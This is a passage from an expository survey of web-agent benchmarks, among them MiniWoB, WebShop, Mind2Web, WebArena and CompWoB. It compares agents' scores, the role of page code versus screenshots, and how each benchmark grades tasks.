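More recent results cover many more tasks. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) tested several models on 625 episodes covering 125 types of MiniWoB task. They ran the tests through BrowserGym, using the same general-purpose agent software for five benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 77.1%. The table gives its results by category, with the numbers of failures calculated from the percentages.

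| Category | Episodes | Success (%) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 160 | 87.5 | 20 |
| Typing | 123 | 84.6 | 19 |
| Dragging | 55 | 16.4 | 46 |
| Workflow | 85 | 98.8 | 1 |
| Widgets | 59 | 83.1 | 10 |
| Comprehension | 52 | 71.2 | 15 |
| Reasoning | 91 | 64.8 | 32 |
| All | 625 | 77.1 | 143 |

RCI and WebGUM attempted fewer than half as many types of task, so the 77.1% doesn't mean that agents have got worse since 2023. Gemini did best on workflow tasks, failing only one of 85 episodes. These tasks may resemble the compound tasks of 2017, which were among the hardest in the benchmark and on which the agent of Shi and colleagues reached 4.3% of the human rate.

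Dragging accounts for nearly a third of the failures, and without it the success rate would be 83%. The dragging tasks are feasible for agents that control a mouse. CC-Net scored between 79% and 100% on those it attempted, and CAAP between 72% and 100%. The agent software may have made most dragging tasks very difficult for any model, since an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the same 16.4% as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the equal scores could be a coincidence.

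On the reasoning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-4B, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, both scored 64.8%. The somewhat larger Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.9%. If these tasks tested reasoning, Gemini, the stronger model, should have been well ahead. Some tasks may need information the agent doesn't receive or actions it can't take, so every model fails them. This is hard to check because the published results are by category.

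MiniWoB can stop distinguishing strong models well before their scores reach 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 77.1%, 74.7% and 74.1%. With 625 episodes, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. The benchmark still clearly distinguishes small models: Qwen3.5-2B scored 11.8%, while the version with twice as many parameters scored 61.1%.

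A newer model, or the same model with software designed for dragging, might do better. On these results, current agents can solve most of the suite, but not all of it. It isn't clear how many of the remaining failures the model caused.

### Too few demonstrations, or no pretraining?

Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the poor results of 2017 to a shortage of demonstrations, and their own agent did improve as they gave it more. The success of language models suggests a different explanation, the lack of pretraining, which Karpathy gave in the interview with Patel that Roytburg (2025) covered in *Fortune* that October.

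He counts his own web project, along with the field's work on games, among several premature attempts to build complete agents. He thinks they lacked the "power of representation". A *representation* is the way a network encodes its input internally. A good one already distinguishes a button from its label and captures how the two are related, so the agent has much less to learn from rewards.

Either too few demonstrations or a lack of pretraining could explain the 2017 results. If the problem was too few demonstrations, the same sort of network should succeed with many more of them, while if it was the lack of pretraining, a pretrained network should succeed with very few. Later experiments found that both approaches worked on MiniWoB.

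CC-Net is a counterexample to Karpathy's claim that an agent without pretraining "just won't learn" in these environments, because it learned once it had enough recordings. Agents trained with workflow-guided exploration and DOM-Q-Net had already learned many tasks with far fewer recordings or none.

The results of RCI and CAAP also suggest that agents do not always need large numbers of demonstrations. CC-Net used about 23,000 per task, while RCI used two or three. CAAP averaged 94.5% across 73 tasks with 97 demonstrations in total, and 84.5% when the Samsung team removed them all, though its vision software had been trained on MiniWoB screenshots and so had some prior exposure to the pages. Pretraining can largely substitute for demonstrations, and vice versa.

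CAAP's few demonstrations mattered most on particular tasks. Without them, its success rate fell from 100% to 44% on the login form with a popup, and from 100% to 14% on finding the greatest number on a set of cards. It handled ordinary login forms well with or without them. The language model seems to have already had the general knowledge and to have needed the examples mainly for the peculiarities of a page.

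Pretraining on text alone was not enough. Kim and colleagues also tried the original GPT-3, which had no further training in following instructions, and it struggled with the tasks. They suspected the prompts were at fault, because GPT-3 seemed to understand HTML well enough. This fits a distinction Karpathy makes elsewhere in the interview between the knowledge a network gains from pretraining and the general abilities it gains, such as learning from examples in the prompt. An agent like RCI depends on both, and on being able to follow instructions.

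Karpathy's explanation is more useful for someone who wants an agent for a new website, because a few examples are easy to write. But MiniWoB may exaggerate the advantage of pretraining. Its pages have been public since 2016, so training data drawn from much of the web may well include their code. Pretraining might therefore have covered the page layouts and the rules for earning the reward, though not the random names and dates.

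## Tests that take away the page code and other help

The code of a MiniWoB page may be in a language model's training data, and it can also help an agent more directly. Many agents receive the code as input, and for some tasks it contains the answer. Researchers can test how much an agent relies on such help with an *ablation*, an experiment in which they remove one part of a system and measure how much its performance drops.

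If an agent's score falls from 90 to 30 without the DOM, that agent relied heavily on the DOM, but another agent, or the same network trained differently, might not need it. A small drop doesn't prove that an agent ignored the missing input. When a button's label appears in both the DOM and the image, an agent that uses both can lose either one and still score almost as well.

### CC-Net without the DOM or the image

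CC-Net receives both the DOM and an image. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* reports that its performance falls by 75% without the DOM and by much less without the image. A 75% drop from its average of 0.935 would leave about 0.23. Humphreys and colleagues gave no results for individual tasks.

CC-Net can click "Submit" by finding the DOM entry with that text and moving the cursor to the position listed there, without recognising the button in the image. Without the DOM, CC-Net still gets the instruction as text, but it has to learn from clicking alone what the word "Submit" looks like in an image 165 pixels wide.

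Even tasks with drawn shapes and lines did not depend much on the image. The researchers found that the DOM listed the shapes, so an agent could count them by counting entries in the list. On many real websites, a chart is a single element, and the DOM doesn't describe the bars inside it. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that other software would not provide this information, and say that CC-Net's performance from pixels alone needs to improve.

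### A captcha with the answer in the page code

The clearest example is *text-transform*, where the instruction on the Farama Foundation's page is to type the text below into a text field and press "Submit". The text is slightly distorted, like a captcha. A person has to make out the letters, click on the box and type them.

But the DOM also contains the string as plain text, which would make a real captcha useless. If the page shows a tilted and stretched "kTzb" (an invented example), an agent with access to the DOM can copy the four letters without looking at the picture. The task then tests whether the agent can look up a string and type it, rather than whether it can read distorted text.

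An agent can do well on this task by looking up the string in the HTML. RCI, the language-model agent that receives HTML and no image, scored 80% according to results collected by Shaw and colleagues, compared with 86% for people. RCI never saw the distorted letters, so its score isn't evidence that it could read them.

It is less clear how CC-Net reached its score of 0.60. Humphreys and colleagues confirm that it received the string as text, but it has only 1,000 slots for unfamiliar words. There are about 7.3 million four-letter strings of upper- and lower-case letters, or about 7,300 per slot. If CC-Net received the string as a single word, the slot would hardly have helped it spell the answer, and it must have read letters from the image. If it received the letters separately, it could have copied them. An ablation on this task alone would probably show which explanation is right.

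Page code can also lack information that is visible on the screen. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent for live websites, reports that some sites hide digits behind custom fonts. The DOM contains rarely used characters, and only the site's own font displays them as digits. On one site, this affected only 3.5% of a line of text, but that part was the value the agent needed. An agent that relied on the DOM would have failed there, while one that could read the screen might have succeeded.

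### Ready-made strings and direct clicks

The task fields, MiniWoB's dictionary of ready-made strings, also helped CC-Net with typing. In an example from the Farama Foundation's *Observation Space*, the instruction "Click on the OK button" comes with a field called "target" whose value is "OK". Fields like this identify the part of the instruction that matters, as well as saving CC-Net the typing.

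When Humphreys and colleagues removed the task fields, the agent could still fill in forms by highlighting text in the instruction and dragging it into the right box, which it learned from the human recordings. Shaw and colleagues put the drop in performance at roughly 10%.

CC-Net found another way to enter text, but it could drag the words it needed only because MiniWoB pages print the instruction at the top. When someone asks an assistant to book a flight, the request doesn't normally appear on the airline's website, so the agent has to type the city itself. CC-Net did learn to press individual letter keys in text-transform, which has no task fields. The small loss therefore shows that CC-Net could do without the dictionary on MiniWoB, but it is much weaker evidence of how CC-Net would enter text elsewhere.

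In another experiment, the researchers replaced the mouse and keyboard with actions on page elements. The agent could click on an element from the DOM list or enter a task field directly into it. It did worse than with the mouse and keyboard, even though it no longer had to aim. It could not drag, highlight text or click on a particular point in a drawing, so some tasks became impossible. The 2018 agent of Liu and colleagues had similar limits, but they had left out the tasks it could not attempt.

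The recordings were also a poor match for the new actions, because people had used a mouse and many of their movements had no equivalent. The researchers skipped those steps during cloning, but training on the rest still pushed the agent to do tasks as a person with a mouse would, which isn't always the best way for an agent that can select elements directly. They had not tuned the agent for these actions either. The result shows that acting on elements rules out some tasks and that CC-Net's training didn't suit it, but not that it is worse in general. Adding the element actions to the mouse and keyboard, instead of replacing them, brought no improvement.

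### Pix2Act, an agent that sees only the screen

The results of Pix2Act, the agent built by Shaw and colleagues, suggest that CC-Net's 75% loss happened because it had never learned to read a screen, rather than because MiniWoB is too hard without the page code. Pix2Act has to read even the instruction from the screenshot. The researchers draw the mouse pointer on the screenshot and mark whether the button is down. The agent then writes out a mouse or keyboard command, choosing among 32 × 32 positions on the page for mouse actions.

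Pix2Act's network first learned to reconstruct page code from screenshots, so it benefited from page code during training, but it did not use the code of the page it was working on.

Cloning alone had brought Pix2Act to 66.5 on its 59 tasks, and Shaw and colleagues then improved it with *tree search*. At each step, a program tries several actions that the agent rates highly, follows where they lead, and favours those that seem likely to earn a reward. The agent then trains on the successful episodes. Its average score rose to 93.1 after one round and 96.2 after a second. The final agent acts without looking ahead, but its training requires returning to earlier states to try other actions, which live websites rarely allow.

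The table compares it with people and with CC-Net, which had the DOM as well as the image.

| Task | What the agent has to do | People | CC-Net | Pix2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-transform | Type out distorted text | 86 | 60 | 92 |
| click-checkboxes-large | Tick up to 12 named boxes | 87 | 71 | 99 |
| count-shape | Count shapes of a given kind | 82 | 85 | 70 |
| choose-date | Pick a date from a calendar | 97 | 97 | 79 |
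| click-checkboxes-soft | Tick boxes described by synonyms | 73 | 95 | 61 |
| Average of the 59 tasks | | 94.3 | 96.3 | 96.2 |

The averages are practically the same. Shaw and colleagues estimate that CC-Net without the DOM would score only about a quarter as much as Pix2Act on these tasks. They had to assume that the 75% loss applies equally to all tasks, but the gap is too wide for this assumption to matter much. The screen evidently contained enough information for the tasks, but CC-Net had not learned to use it. Most of the difference probably comes from Pix2Act's earlier training on screenshots, since it did far worse without that training. Tree search may explain some of the rest.

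On text-transform, Pix2Act, which could only read the letters on the screen, did much better than CC-Net, which also had the string in the DOM. CC-Net did better at counting shapes, perhaps because it used the list in the DOM, though counting may also be hard for Pix2Act's network. On click-checkboxes-soft, Pix2Act scored 91 after cloning but 61 after further training. It had no DOM at either stage, so the missing DOM can't explain the drop.

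The 59 tasks leave out 45 of the 104 that CC-Net attempted. Shaw and colleagues excluded 13 because they involve scrolling, and another 16 because people had often copied or dragged text in the recordings, which Selenium could not reproduce. (CC-Net learned to do the same when it had no task fields.) Most of the others had animations, menus or controls that the software could not handle. The researchers chose the tasks by whether they could convert the recordings, before considering how well the agent did.

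The choice therefore doesn't inflate Pix2Act's score as dropping its failures would. But the excluded tasks include booking a flight, using a search engine, and forwarding an email, which are among the closest to useful work on a website. Pix2Act's results don't show whether it could do them. CAAP, which also works from the image, later handled some tasks that Pix2Act had not attempted, such as ordinary login forms.

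The page code did give agents a shortcut, but an agent could do most of these 59 tasks about as well without it. For an agent that receives the DOM, a high MiniWoB score is still good evidence that it can follow instructions and operate a form, but weak evidence that it can read a screen.

### Screenshots and page code in recent agents

Language models that accept images now have far more visual training than Pix2Act had, and some no longer need the page code for ordinary controls. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,910 short tasks with date pickers, sliders, tables and other common parts of web pages. In one condition, the model received a screenshot and the page's *accessibility tree*, a compact description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers and similar tools. It acted on an element by giving the element's number. In the other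 condition, the model received only the screenshot and had to give the coordinates of each click.

| Model | Screenshot and tree (%) | Screenshot only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 48.9 |

GPT-5 mini lost 34 points and GPT-5.4 gained two on the same tasks in the same software. As with CC-Net and Pix2Act, the loss depends more on the agent than on the page. But the experiment changes both the input and the actions, so GPT-5 mini may have failed some tasks because it clicked in the wrong place, even though it read the screen correctly. Guan and colleagues also kept the target values out of the DOM and the accessibility tree, so no model could look up the answer there, as it could in text-transform.

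On pages with no clutter, GPT-5.4 did better without the tree, scoring 86.1% from the screenshot alone and 81.6% with the tree. With moderate clutter, its score from the screenshot alone fell to 72.6%, while its score with the tree was 82.3%. MiniWoB pages have little clutter, so good results there from screenshots alone may overstate how well an agent would handle a crowded website.

Acting directly on the page's elements still has the drawback that Humphreys and colleagues found. Guan and colleagues also ran the models in Browser-Use, a separate tool that works through the DOM. Browser-Use had the highest overall scores, but on tasks such as dragging cards between columns it averaged 29.7%, compared with 57.4% when the models used screenshots and coordinates.

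These tests cover single controls, whereas a website requires an agent to use many in a row. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) has 152 tasks on six mock websites in Russian, including a hotel search and a grocery service. The model Qwen3.8-27B completed between 112 and 116 tasks when it had the DOM and screenshots, and 73 with screenshots alone. This suggests that page code still helps some models considerably on realistic sites. The evidence is weaker than the comparison by Guan and colleagues, because the agent software also differed and there was only one run of each. Fara-1.5-9B, a smaller model trained to operate computers, completed 97 tasks from screenshots, so an agent can complete more than Qwen's 73 without the DOM.

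More page code isn't always better. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), stronger models did better with the full HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker ones often did worse. Because some software offers no clean structure to read, *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on computers and phones, uses only screenshots for its main results.

*A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a case in which neither a screenshot nor the accessibility tree was enough. The agent first had to deal with a privacy notice covering a flight-booking page. With the screenshot, it recognised the notice but kept clicking in the wrong place. With the accessibility tree, it didn't detect that the notice was in the way and tried to use the form behind it. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes designs that combine the two, because many websites have incomplete accessibility information, which makes the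 tree unreliable on its own.

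## How later benchmarks changed the tasks

Hiding the page code from an agent makes some MiniWoB tasks harder, but each is still a short task on one small page. From 2022, researchers built benchmarks that changed the tasks themselves. In WebShop, an agent shops in a simulated online store. Mind2Web uses saved pages from 137 real websites, and WebArena runs working copies of several kinds of website.

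### WebShop: shopping across several pages

In *WebShop* (2022), Yao, Chen and colleagues criticized MiniWoB because its tasks don't require long chains of decisions across different pages, and because its reliance on single clicks and key presses makes it difficult to scale up. John Yang, who co-wrote *WebShop*, still praised World of Bits in his notes on the paper by Shi and colleagues, calling it the most outstanding of the early attempts to use web tasks for training language agents.

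WebShop has about 1.18 million products, with descriptions copied from Amazon. The agent receives an instruction and has to buy a product that fits it. The shop has four kinds of page: search, results, product and further details. The agent either types a query, such as `search[red shoes]`, or chooses a button by its text, such as `choose[Size 9]`. It can go back, compare products and try another query. The agent can search for anything because the researchers run the whole shop, including its search engine. FormWoB's recordings covered only web requests that somebody had already made.

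Crowdworkers wrote the 12,087 requests. Each worker saw a product and described it for an imaginary shopping assistant, without copying the full title. When the agent clicks "Buy", the episode ends and code calculates the reward:

r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is low enough) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The code represents this as two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price. If the agent buys a waterproof black-and-blue pair for $80 with hard soles, it meets three of the four requirements and gets 0.75. The factor r_type lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, since products as different as butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free".

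An episode counts as a success only if the reward is 1, but the agent doesn't have to buy the exact product that the worker saw. This is sensible, because many red shirts may satisfy a request for one. The weak point is the list of attributes. A program picked out common phrases from the product descriptions, and the researchers removed the ones that made no sense. The agent could therefore lose part of the reward for buying a shoe with soft soles if the shoe's description used different words.

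### Mind2Web: many real websites, but only as snapshots

WebShop has realistic products, but all its tasks are purchases in the same shop. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) built *Mind2Web* to test agents on websites with different designs. They objected that MiniWoB and similar benchmarks simplified the web, covered few kinds of task, and often gave the agent step-by-step instructions, such as to type "New York" in the location field, click the search button and choose the tab for tomorrow. They preferred to ask what the weather will be in New York tomorrow and let the agent work out the steps.

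Crowdworkers proposed tasks for popular American websites and then demonstrated them, while a tool saved the page at every step. After checking, the researchers kept 2,350 tasks. The average page has 1,135 elements, and the average task takes 7.3 actions. Deng and colleagues give averages of 28 elements and 3.6 actions for MiniWoB++.

At each step, the agent receives the task, the saved page and the correct actions up to that point, and predicts what the person did next, without operating the website itself. The step is correct if the agent picks the right element and the right operation (clicking, typing or selecting an option). A task counts as a success only if every step is correct. One of the agents that Deng and colleagues tested got 52.0% of the steps right on average but succeeded on only 5.2% of the tasks.

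Such grading can fail an agent that takes a different but valid route. If the worker found a hotel through the search box and the agent opens a menu that leads to the same hotel, the agent fails. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept equivalent elements on the same page. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which describes an agent tested on these tasks, reports that some equivalent elements still counted as wrong. That agent also clicked on a text box before typing in it, as people normally do, whereas the correct answer in Mind2Web was to type immediately.

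In another respect, the grading is lenient because each step begins from the correct history. The agent never has to notice a mistake and recover from it, which was the main difficulty for the 2017 agent on the flight sites.

Mind2Web resembles FormWoB in using saved pages and QAWoB in using tasks that crowdworkers came up with, but this isn't evidence that Deng and colleagues took the design from either. They set aside 177 tasks on websites that don't appear in the training data, and another 912 from two whole areas of the web, information and services. Mind2Web can therefore measure how well an agent transfers to an unfamiliar website, though only one predicted action at a time.

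### WebArena: working websites that keep their data

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) wanted websites that had real content and that an agent could use. They credit MiniWoB++ with letting the agent interact freely and with checking the outcome, but not with a realistic environment or the variety of tasks that people do. They credit Mind2Web, FormWoB and QAWoB with realism and variety, but not with free interaction or outcome checking. The rating on outcome checking is a little harsh on FormWoB, whose reward depended on the submitted form and not on the route the agent took.

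The researchers chose the websites by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They set up an online shop, a discussion forum like Reddit, a copy of the programmers' site GitLab, and the administration pages of an online store. They also added tools and reference works, including a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Everything runs on the researchers' own machines with data from the corresponding real sites, and a script restores the original data after a test.

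WebArena has 812 tasks made from 241 templates. One task requires the agent to find art museums in Pittsburgh on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on the map, and write the route into a file on GitLab. The agent can keep several tabs open.

For questions, the code compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the answer must match the reference exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning, as judged by GPT-4. For tasks that change something on the website, a program inspects the site afterwards, so the agent can complete the task by any route. If the task is to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York, the program opens the latest post and checks that it is in the "nyc" forum and contains the words "a car in NYC".

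This clearly improves on matching recorded actions, but the program checks only what its author thought of. An agent that posted the question twice would apparently pass, because the latest post would still be correct. If an answer only has to contain certain words, an agent could also pass by listing every customer in the shop instead of naming the right one.

Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't provide, and the agent should say so. Judging by the published scores, there are about 36 of these, so an agent that always gave up would score 4.4%. Google's text-bison-001, the weakest model tested, scored 5.05%. Recognising impossible tasks can conflict with persistence, and any assistant has to manage that conflict. When GPT-4 was instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done.

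### The four designs compared

The element counts in this table come from Deng and colleagues.

| | MiniWoB++ | WebShop | Mind2Web | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per task | One | Several, in one shop | Often several, on one website | Often several, sometimes on different websites |
| Average elements per page | 28 | 38 | 1,135 | Not given |
| Lasting changes to a site's data | None | None: "Buy" ends the episode | None: the pages are snapshots | Yes, until a reset |
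| Who wrote the instructions | Researchers, mostly as templates | Crowdworkers who saw a product | Crowdworkers, with corrections by researchers | Researchers, as templates |
| Grading | Code checks the outcome | Code compares the purchase with the request | Code compares each action with a recording | Code or GPT-4 checks the answer, or code inspects the site |

Later benchmarks were more realistic in some ways but not others. Mind2Web has the most varied pages, but agents can't explore them. WebArena lets agents explore websites and change things on them, but only on the handful of sites that the researchers set up.

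### Booking a flight outside MiniWoB

On MiniWoB's flight-booking page, the instruction gives two airports and a date and specifies which available flight to choose. All the information the agent needs is on the page, and each new episode starts fresh, regardless of what the agent booked in the last one.

Suppose instead that someone asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for a friend's wedding, arriving the evening before and not costing too much. The agent first has to find the wedding date, perhaps in an email, and remember it when it moves to another site. It has to choose an airline or travel site and find the search form on a page with hundreds of other elements, possibly behind a privacy notice. Then it has to compare the results, decide whether a lower fare is worth a long stopover, and perhaps go back and try another airport.

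An agent that books a flight also has to enter the passenger's details and pay, and if it submits the payment twice, the passenger may end up with two tickets. It therefore has to check whether the first attempt went through before it tries again. *OS-Omni* describes an agent that made five confirmed bookings on a mock travel site but failed the task because it had booked one trip twice and left out another.

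The agent may also need to ask a question or change its plan. In XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the agent can ask questions of a simulated user who knows certain facts. New emails or chat messages may arrive while it works. For the wedding, that could be a message that the ceremony has moved to Friday. An agent that read its email only at the start would then book the wrong flight, even if it filled in every field as planned.

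WebShop covers searching and comparing, Mind2Web covers crowded pages, and WebArena has tasks that span several sites and make lasting changes. None of the three includes a user who can answer the agent's questions. They also leave out some obstacles on purpose. WebArena avoids live websites because captchas and changing content would make comparisons between agents unfair, but an assistant working for a person would have to deal with both.

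### What a person wants

The wedding request raises a difficulty that Humphreys and colleagues describe in *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*. They distinguish understanding what a person wants from turning a stated goal into actions on a device. MiniWoB++ is a starting point only for the second. Its instructions are scripted and its code maps them exactly to rewards, which they say puts aside "the difficulties of dealing with human intent, language, and preferences".

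"Not costing too much" has no single right answer that code could check. People differ on whether avoiding a stopover is worth paying €50 more, so a grader would need to know who made the request.

The later benchmarks have more natural instructions but still need definite answers. WebShop's crowdworkers wrote instructions in their own words, but the product they had seen determined what counted as correct. Deng and colleagues revised 390 of Mind2Web's 2,350 task descriptions to match the recorded actions better. The revisions made the grading fairer but also removed some of the vagueness that an assistant would have to handle.

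People can misunderstand even carefully written instructions. Five computer science students completed 78% of a sample of WebArena tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute half of the failures to misread requests, incomplete answers and unfinished work. One student, for example, gave the travel distance when asked for the travel time.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) based many of its 200 live-website tasks on volunteers' browsing histories, to get closer to what people really do online. But a language model then rewrote the requests to add details such as particular sites and price ranges, largely because results can't be graded consistently unless the request is specific. The average request is 272 words long, more than most people would write to an assistant.

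The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 is a partial solution, because a request can omit details that the agent has to ask for. However, the simulated user can answer only from facts the designers supplied. For example, it may be able to give the date of a wedding, but it won't revise the request in response to prices.

### BrowserGym and the present uses of MiniWoB

Each benchmark had its own software, so testing one agent on several took a lot of programming. BrowserGym gives them a common interface. It first appeared in *WorkArena* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) extended it to six families of benchmarks, including MiniWoB and WebArena.

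Each task in BrowserGym consists of two functions. `setup()` opens the starting page and returns the goal. `validate()` runs after every action and returns the reward and whether the task is over. How the reward is determined varies widely between tasks. According to *WorkArena++* (2024), `validate()` checks both the open pages and the ServiceNow database for an office task, whereas a MiniWoB page calculates its own reward.

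In BrowserGym, the agent always receives the goal, a list of open tabs, the DOM, the accessibility tree, a screenshot, and any error message from its last action. It can click a button with a command like `click("169")`, where 169 is the number BrowserGym has given the button. The same agent can therefore attempt a MiniWoB page and a WebArena task without changes to its code.

The benchmarks share an interface but still differ in difficulty and convenience. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest a limit of 10 steps for MiniWoB and 30 for WebArena. WebArena's websites also need a reset before the next agent can use them, and agents that run at the same time can interfere with each other, for example by adding products to the same shopping cart. MiniWoB episodes share no data, so researchers can run many at once.

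MiniWoB is also cheaper to run than later benchmarks. When Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all 625 MiniWoB episodes cost $23.11, or about 4 cents each. A WebArena task cost about 17 cents, and a task from the second level of WorkArena about $1.27. MiniWoB episodes took 3.7 steps on average, compared with 33.8 on that level of WorkArena. Prices have changed since 2024, but MiniWoB will remain cheaper because its tasks are shorter and its pages are smaller.

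MiniWoB's small tasks make it useful for checking code. If a new agent can't click a plain button, the likely cause is a bug in its software, and a researcher can find that out in a minute for a few cents. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues use MiniWoB in their sample code for launching an experiment. The small tasks are also good for testing single skills. If an agent fails to drag an item on a MiniWoB page, dragging is probably the problem, whereas a 30-step task could have failed at almost any step.

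MiniWoB is also an easy source of practice tasks. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li et al., 2026) tested whether agents can reuse experience from one environment in another. MiniWoB++ is one of its ten environments, alongside WebShop and Mind2Web, and provides 221 of about 12,500 training examples and 48 of 1,230 test tasks. In a study like this, MiniWoB only has to add some variety, so it matters little that strong agents already do well on most of its tasks.

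### How difficult the realistic benchmarks are now

Agents in 2026 do well on short computer tasks but still fail most of the longest ones. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July the best agents exceeded 85% on a revised version of the original OSWorld, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. People had scored 72% on the original. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, and the best agent in the June paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them. Epoch AI explains that full completion means passing every checkpoint. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists later full-completion scores of 28.25% for Simular's agent Sai and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The developers reported both scores, and Anthropic's run used modified tasks and grading, so it isn't directly comparable with the June result. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports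 for GPT-6 Astra gives credit for unfinished work and covers only a subset of the tasks, so it isn't comparable with these scores. On Odysseys, which uses live websites, the best model that Jang and colleagues tested in April, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement in 44.5% of tasks.

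## The same agents on small, chained and realistic tasks

Running one agent on both MiniWoB and live websites helps show how much harder the websites are. The model and prompt stay the same, so a lower score on the websites must come from the tasks, how researchers grade them, or how well the agent's software suits them. Comparing RCI's MiniWoB score with a newer agent's score on live websites is weaker evidence, because the two agents also differ in model, prompt, inputs and available actions.

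### Joining MiniWoB tasks together

The smallest change is to ask for two MiniWoB tasks instead of one. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, a set of 50 combinations of MiniWoB tasks. In one of them, the agent has to tick certain boxes, enter a password and close a dialog window. The instruction links the parts with phrases like "and then", and the agent earns the reward only if it gets every part right.

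Thirty of the CompWoB tasks have two parts, ten have three, and five have between four and eight. The remaining five move from one page to another, for example from a login form to an inbox. Most of the parts come from 26 MiniWoB tasks on which earlier agents had averaged at least 80%. A CompWoB task takes 7.2 steps on average, twice as many as a MiniWoB task and about as many as a Mind2Web task, but the pages are still simple.

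Furuta and colleagues tested prompted and fine-tuned agents, running 100 episodes per task. The prompted agents were RCI, AdaPlanner and Synapse (from Zheng, Wang and colleagues' *SYNAPSE*, 2023). The fine-tuned agents were smaller language models trained on recordings of single tasks. HTML-T5++, which the researchers trained on 282,000 episodes, was the best fine-tuned agent on both single and joined tasks. No agent received an example of a joined task.

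The prompted agents averaged 94.0% on single tasks and 24.9% on joined ones. The fine-tuned agents started lower, at 85.4%, but fell only to 54.8%.

Some of this fall is arithmetic. If an agent completes 95% of single tasks, and a mistake in one part doesn't affect the next, it should complete about 90% (0.95²) of two-part tasks and 86% (0.95³) of three-part tasks. The table extends this calculation to all of CompWoB, counting the tasks with page transitions as two-part and the five longest as six-part. All figures are percentages.

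| Agent | Single tasks | Joined tasks, predicted | Joined tasks, actual | Joined tasks, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned agent | 95.2 | 88 | 61.5 | 34.3 |
| RCI with GPT-4 | 94.0 | 85 | 56.0 | 43.5 |
| RCI with GPT-3.5 | 90.6 | 78 | 28.7 | 19.2 |

HTML-T5++ fell 27 points short of the prediction. If errors were independent, its 61.5% success rate would mean that it completed each part only about 82% of the time, instead of 95%. The prediction is probably too low, since the single-task average includes many tasks harder than the ones in CompWoB. Joining the tasks therefore made each part harder, at least for this agent.

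The evidence from RCI is weaker because its single-task scores are the published ones, which the Samsung team could not reproduce. The team measured 76.9%, which would predict 53% on the joined tasks, close to what RCI achieved with GPT-4. CompWoB's parts are easier than average, so 53% is likely too low, but the true shortfall could still be much smaller than the one in the table.

Many failures came from skipped steps. In one example, the agent had to enter the password "UBKR" in two boxes, tick a checkbox and click "Submit". AdaPlanner typed the password twice without first clicking either password box. With GPT-4, agents skipped fewer steps, but small slips such as wrong capital letters made up a larger share of the failures.

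To see which combinations were hardest, Furuta and colleagues also multiplied the success rates of the parts and compared the product with the agents' average success on the joined task. The correlation was 0.69, so the difficulty of the parts accounts for roughly half of the variation (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Agents also did worse with longer instructions and more deeply nested page code. These correlations don't establish a cause, because a task with more parts usually has a longer instruction too.

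The examples in the prompts may explain some of the fall. RCI received examples of the first two parts at most, and Synapse received examples of only one part. Even with GPT-4, Synapse completed 41.4% of the joined tasks. The researchers argue that nobody can prepare an example for every request a user might make. This is a good reason to test agents without such examples, but the scores therefore don't measure what the same models could do with one suitable demonstration.

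### Reversing the instructions

In another test, the researchers changed the word order of the instructions but kept the buttons and required actions the same. For example, the instruction might be to select a box and click "Submit" after clicking the "previous" button, so the agent has to start with the step mentioned last.

The fine-tuned agents' success rate fell from 54.8% to 31.0%, a loss of 43% of their successes, and the prompted agents' rate fell from 24.9% to 18.0%, a loss of 28%. RCI with GPT-4 did worse than HTML-T5++ on ordinary joined tasks but beat every fine-tuned agent on reversed ones by at least nine points.

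A likely reason is that the fine-tuned agents had learned from a very large number of recordings in which people's requests listed the actions in the order they had to be done. The agents could operate the page, but they relied on MiniWoB's instructions following that order, which ordinary requests don't reliably do. Their high scores on the single tasks did not reveal this reliance.

These tests date from 2023. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 roughly doubled RCI's score on both kinds of joined task, so current models would presumably do much better.

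### Synapse on MiniWoB++ and Mind2Web

CompWoB changes the length and wording of a task but keeps the toy pages. The change from MiniWoB++ to the real web pages of Mind2Web is much larger, and Zheng and colleagues tested Synapse on both.

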